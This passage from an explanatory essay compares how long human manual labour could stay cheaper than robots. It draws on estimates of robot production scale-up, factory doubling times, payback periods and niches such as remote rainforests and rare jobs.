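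More efficient machines could increase competition for energy, because their owners could afford to pay more for it. Even if a 20-watt AI's work sold for only $1 an hour, its owner could pay up to $50 per kWh before hardware costs.

Owners of land and energy would gain from these prices whether or not anyone wanted to hire them. Shulman suggests that if waste heat became the limit, an international agreement could give each country a quota, perhaps based on its population. Each country could then charge machine owners for using its quota and share the money among its citizens. People who owned no land and had no claim on such a quota would face higher food prices without income from either.

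## Where, and for how long, could human bodies stay cheaper?

If robots that could do most physical jobs went on sale tomorrow, people would still do most of the world's physical work for at least several years, because factories would need that long to build enough robots. Estimates range from about five to twenty years. After that, people would stay cheaper mainly in low-wage countries and in remote places where machines are hard to power and repair.

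### Billions of workers and few useful robots

About 186 million people are unemployed worldwide, or 4.9 percent of the workforce, according to UN News (2026). That leaves about 3.6 billion in work. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the trade federation IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, or one for every 720 workers. Most are mechanical arms that stay in one place and repeat the same task.

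Humanoids are far scarcer. Makers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, about five times as many as a year earlier, according to market research in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, counted just over 22,000, of which more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research, education and data collection (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*). Manufacturing received 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots in total.

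While robots were scarce, their owners could charge almost as much as a worker costs, as chip owners could in the first years of AGI. The low wage ceilings calculated earlier would therefore apply only once robots were plentiful. Until then, people would keep manual jobs because their bodies already exist, and their low energy use would hardly matter.

### AI plans and people do the lifting

Companies can copy software much faster than they can build robots, so AI may be able to manage physical work well before robots can do it. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought call this phase AI-directed human labour. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow the job and give advice. The AI could also use the recordings to improve a whole factory's methods, and could coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. Office workers whose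 mental work had been taken over by AI would do this physical work too.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold without any new robots. They expect a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from more people doing manual work. These multiply to 12, which they round to 10.

The doubling from better workers assumes that AI could make the average worker as productive as the best. Studies within single firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. American labourers' pay also ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, although it varies with location and type of job as well as skill. AI can tell a bricklayer which brick to lay next, but it cannot pass on strength or practised manual skill. But AI might find better methods than today's best workers use.

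The tripling comes from comparing top firms with the average firm. Top firms are about three times as productive, with a range of 1.7 to 3.7 in the underlying research. Davidson and Hadshar chose a less extreme standard for firms than for workers because AI could not quickly give every firm better equipment. But top firms probably also employ better workers, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the advantage twice.

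The world's manual workforce looks unlikely to double. Nearly a quarter of workers have jobs with some exposure to generative AI, according to the International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025). If all of them switched to manual work and everyone else already did it, the manual workforce would grow by only 31 percent. Adding the 407 million people who want a job and don't have one would bring the increase to nearly 50 percent. The increase could be larger, because many of the remaining workers teach, nurse or sell things, so the current manual workforce is smaller than this calculation assumes. A doubling is more plausible in rich countries, where more people work at desks, but some of those people would be too old or unwell for manual work, and others would rather live on savings or benefits.

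| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious figure |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | 1.5× |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | 1.7× |
| More manual workers | 2× | 1.3× |
| Total | about 10× | about 3× |

Even a threefold rise would need more materials and machines. Under the standard formula used earlier, doubling the number of workers raises output by only about 60 percent if capital receives a third of income and the amount of equipment stays the same. Night shifts could get more output from existing machines, but mines and power stations would also have to expand.

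The effect on manual wages is uncertain. Better instructions from AI make each worker more valuable, but former office workers moving into manual jobs push pay down. Davidson and Hadshar add that pay might become more equal, because workers who follow the same AI's instructions are easier to swap for one another.

People might also refuse to work this way. In Asterisk's debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He hopes nobody would put up with it.

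### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd suggests that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. The estimate compares the weight of cars and robots. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity carried over to robots weighing about 80 kilograms each, the industry could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds up to a billion.

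An estimate based on floor space is much lower. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars per square foot, so if they all switched to humanoids, they would make about 80 million a year, a tenth of Todd's estimate. A robot is much lighter than a car, but it has many joints to assemble.

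Those joints need precision gearboxes, which are the scarcest parts. At six planetary gearboxes per robot, the world's output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A billion humanoids would need 2,000 times as many gearboxes. Makers could expand production fairly easily, since these gearboxes don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do. Robots with highly dexterous hands could each need three or more times as many gearboxes, although warehouse work may not require such hands.

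Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because they can do most manual work. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and usually more than two years in the West. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. In the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

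Ten million robots working nonstop would match the hours of about 44 million full-time workers, only 1.2 percent of the people employed worldwide. But the estimate of ten million leaves out robots that help build more robots, and assumes that human managers and engineers run the expansion. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

Todd also gives a slower case, in which robot makers cannot use car factories and output doubles every year. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year would then take 17 years. Output in 2026 is about 50,000 a year, and starting from there would take just over 14 years.

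### How fast could robots make more robots?

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate, using two methods, that the number of robots could double in about a year once AI can control them as well as people control their bodies. The most recent doubling took six years.

The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its buildings and machines, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as they are worth. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI to run factories far better than people do.

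The second estimate is based on how quickly a robot could earn back its price. A $100,000 robot that works day and night, and does twice as much per hour as an average labourer, would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But robots that multiplied this fast would soon need new factories, and building a factory in weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one to two years, which Davidson and Hadshar again shorten because AI would replace the engineers and managers. They call their work a rough research note, and in one place they suggest "a few years" for the first doublings.

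### Binder's input-output calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, started with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

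The tables show, for example, how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make a car. Other tables show how much equipment each industry owns. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computers, which become two more products that the economy has to make. If nobody consumes anything, each product has to satisfy this equation:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + (growth rate × equipment needed)

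The answer is the highest growth rate at which every industry can get what it needs from the others. Suppose an economy has $100 of machinery and makes $75 of goods a year after paying for materials. If $5 of that replaces worn-out machinery and the other $70 goes into additional machinery, the economy grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in 0.69/0.7 years, or about one year.

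Binder's technical essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, adds obstacles one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times:

| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
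| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on this calculation. Making robots takes only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery together take more than a third. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

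These doubling times apply to an economy already reorganised around making machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* starts from today's American economy, which mostly makes consumer goods and services. With realistic delays, the economy's energy output takes four to five years to double, and the next doubling takes about half as long. In the faster version, where factories run day and night, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

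Twenty million robots running nonstop would work as many hours as 88 million full-time workers, which is more than half of American employment but only about 2 percent of the world's. So robots could do most of the physical work in one rich country while people still did nearly all of it elsewhere. Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom, since investors would compete for anyone who could help build machines.

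Converting old factories helps less than Todd's argument suggests. In Binder's model, it brings forward the first doubling of energy output by a few months at most. Most existing buildings and equipment either make things people need or, like houses, can't be used to make machines. Robot makers could still use converted car factories to produce the first robots sooner, even if this did little for the economy as a whole.

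The calculation assumes that the necessary AI and robots already exist. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, a reader argues that advanced chip factories could hold everything back because they are complex and slow to build. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, but accepts that growth could slow sharply if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as the calculation assumes. Binder had not studied chip production in detail, so its effect on growth remains a serious uncertainty.

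### The six-week payback

To show why investors would want robots, Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. It would do about $263,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

The example assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, never stops and always has $30-an-hour work to do. It also leaves out maintenance, computing and supervision. The next table changes the wage, then applies the same test to the late-2026 American robot described earlier, including its running costs:

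| Robot | Cost of the worker it replaces | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, around the clock, no running costs | $30 an hour | 6 weeks |
| Same | $7 an hour | 6 months |
| Same | 50 cents an hour | 6.8 years |
| $100,000, half human speed, 4,000 hours a year | $50 an hour | 2.8 years |

The late-2026 robot lasts three years, barely long enough to pay for itself. A robot that replaced a 50-cent worker would probably wear out long before it paid for itself, even with no running costs.

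Low-wage countries are among the places where human bodies would stay cheaper longest. Nearly 300 million workers live on less than $3 a day, according to UN News. Robot makers would sell to high-wage employers first, and to the lowest-wage employers only after costs had fallen much further. But workers in poor countries could lose their jobs before any robots arrived there. Clothing workers compete with factories all over the world, and if robots in a rich country made shirts for less, buyers would switch. Builders and market traders are safer because they serve local customers.

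### Why Lee expects 10 to 20 years

In the Asterisk debate, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots in use. Lee bases this on how earlier machines spread. Six years before the debate, Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements, seemed to work well and looked ready to be used everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits slowed its growth.

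Reliability is central to Lee's argument. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wore out every week, building more robots would only create more repairs.

Cotra suspects that AI is the main obstacle. If so, a software breakthrough could make every existing robot useful at once, and robots built during the current growth in production would count towards the total.

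The estimates look further apart than they are because they start from different points:

| Estimate | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Robots can do many human jobs | A billion a year within about 5 years, or much longer without car factories |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand surges at the end of 2027 | 1.5–10 million a year by the end of 2030 |
| Forethought | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies | Numbers double in about a year |
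| Binder | Machines can do all work | Tens of millions in 4 years, hundreds of millions in 8 |
| Lee | A prototype has human abilities | 100 million to a billion in 10–20 years |

Binder's estimate of hundreds of millions in eight years is close to the fast end of Lee's range. Todd's estimate of a billion a year is the outlier, and the floor-space and gearbox figures make it less plausible. Forecasters disagree more about the starting point, when AI will be able to sustain and expand its own physical infrastructure without people. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

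### The case for people in a rainforest

Tropical rainforests are among the places where human workers are most likely to keep a lasting advantage. Heat and damp corrode a robot's electrical contacts, and mud gets into its joints. Falling trees cut power lines, and roads wash away. A robot working there needs cooling, sealed casings, frequent cleaning and a supply of spare parts. A person's skin heals, their immune system fights infections, and they can eat food that grows nearby.

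A 300-watt robot that works eight hours a day uses about 17 kWh in a week. Batteries holding that much would weigh about 84 kilograms, at the 0.2 kWh per kilogram given earlier. A person needs about 20 kWh of food for the week, including nights, which is less than 5 kilograms of dry rice. But a small petrol generator could charge the robot for a week on roughly 7 kilograms of fuel, so energy alone would not prevent robots from working in the forest.

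Repairs could matter more. If a robot needs a technician after every 200 hours of work, a $100 visit in a city would add 50 cents to the cost of each hour. A visit that costs $2,000 because the technician has to travel by boat would add $10.

People also cost more to support in remote places. They catch malaria and break bones, and employers often have to bring in food and fly injured workers out. Workers who gather their own food have less time for the job. The cost advantage is therefore greatest for people who already live nearby and know the area, but there are far too few such jobs to employ billions of people.

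### Rare and varied jobs

The other lasting niche is work that comes up too rarely to pay for special equipment. If a $200,000 machine saves $30 an hour, it needs nearly 6,700 hours of work to cover its price. For a job that takes 50 hours a year, that would take more than 130 years.

There are many such jobs. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles to replace cables and crawling under buildings to connect them. A robot might do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but if it cannot do the last 1 percent, somebody has to be there. Lee thinks a modern economy might need millions of people for these jobs, or even hundreds of millions, because the jobs are scattered around the world.

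A similar argument applies to people who combine several ordinary skills. A passable plumber who also speaks the local dialect and knows every old building in town may have no direct competitor. Studying thousands of such small roles to automate each one could cost more than it saved.

These arguments are strong against single-purpose machines but weaker against a general-purpose robot, which could work under a building in the morning and up a pole in the afternoon. Its owner would not need new equipment for each task, and once one robot had learned a rare job, every copy of its software could do it. Human bodies would therefore keep their advantage in rare jobs only if AI remained worse than people at learning unfamiliar work. By definition, AGI with suitable robots would not have that weakness.

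Even a lasting niche might not support many workers. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move over from the automated tasks. Before production grew, though, the remaining tasks would need only about 180 million of the world's 3.6 billion workers, and the rest would compete for the same jobs and push down wages.

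### Machines do not have to copy people

Much of the case that human bodies could stay cheaper assumes that a machine must do a job the way a person does. Binder argues that factories need dexterity today because engineers designed every process for workers with hands. A power tool has a grip and a trigger, but engineers could bolt the tool directly onto a robot arm. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch, so a capable AI might do a lot with crude grippers.

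People have also used remote-controlled machines for decades in places where they can't safely go, such as deep water and rooms containing radioactive material. Those machines were expensive partly because each one needed a skilled operator, a cost that AI could remove.

Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid because most existing equipment suits people, with more efficient shapes coming later. Lee is more sceptical about robots but agrees that the workplace could change too. If reliable robots with clumsy hands became cheap, companies could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs.

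Companies can also move the work somewhere easier for machines. People still tap most natural rubber by hand in hot, wet places, but factories can compete by making synthetic rubber, without robots that tap trees. Similarly, a drone could survey a forest from the air instead of walking through it. But redesigning work costs money, and it would happen last in places with little work to do. Cheap labour also delays it, as it has with rubber tapping.

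Machines may eventually gain some of the body's other advantages. Cotra suggests that advanced AI could develop self-replicating machines that are partly biological. Lee thinks this might take decades, because ordinary manufacturing has no equivalent of a finger that heals after a cut.

### Jobs that customers or the law reserve for people

Some people will keep their jobs for reasons unrelated to cost. Binder mentions babysitting and singing as work we may still want people to do. Aviation rules require two pilots on large passenger aircraft, even though computers do much of the flying. Todd expects some institutions to demand that robots perform better than people before letting them replace anyone, and thinks a public backlash could lead to robots being banned from many uses.

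People keep some jobs because they are cheaper than machines, and others because someone wants a human to do the work. We can tell the two apart by asking whether anyone would still want a person if a machine did the job equally well for free. Parents might still choose a human babysitter, but a mining company would switch to the machine.

| Why a person does the work | Example | What could end it |
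|---|---|---|
| Robots are scarce | Factory work during a robot boom | Enough robot factories |
| Wages are very low | Farm work in a poor country | Much cheaper robots |
| Conditions are hard on machines | Work deep in a forest | Tougher machines, or moving the work |
| Customers prefer people | Live singing | A change in taste |
| The law requires a person | Airline pilots | A change in the law |

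Only jobs that people keep because human labour is cheaper than machines support the argument that human efficiency limits automation. Most of these jobs depend on a shortage of robots or on poverty, and would still exist even if human bodies used three times as much energy. The main exception is work in harsh places, where the body's ability to store energy and heal lowers the cost.

How much workers can charge also depends on why a human does the job. Forest workers will lose the work if they ask for more than a robot costs, but singers can charge far more than a machine would cost if their audience wants a live human performance.
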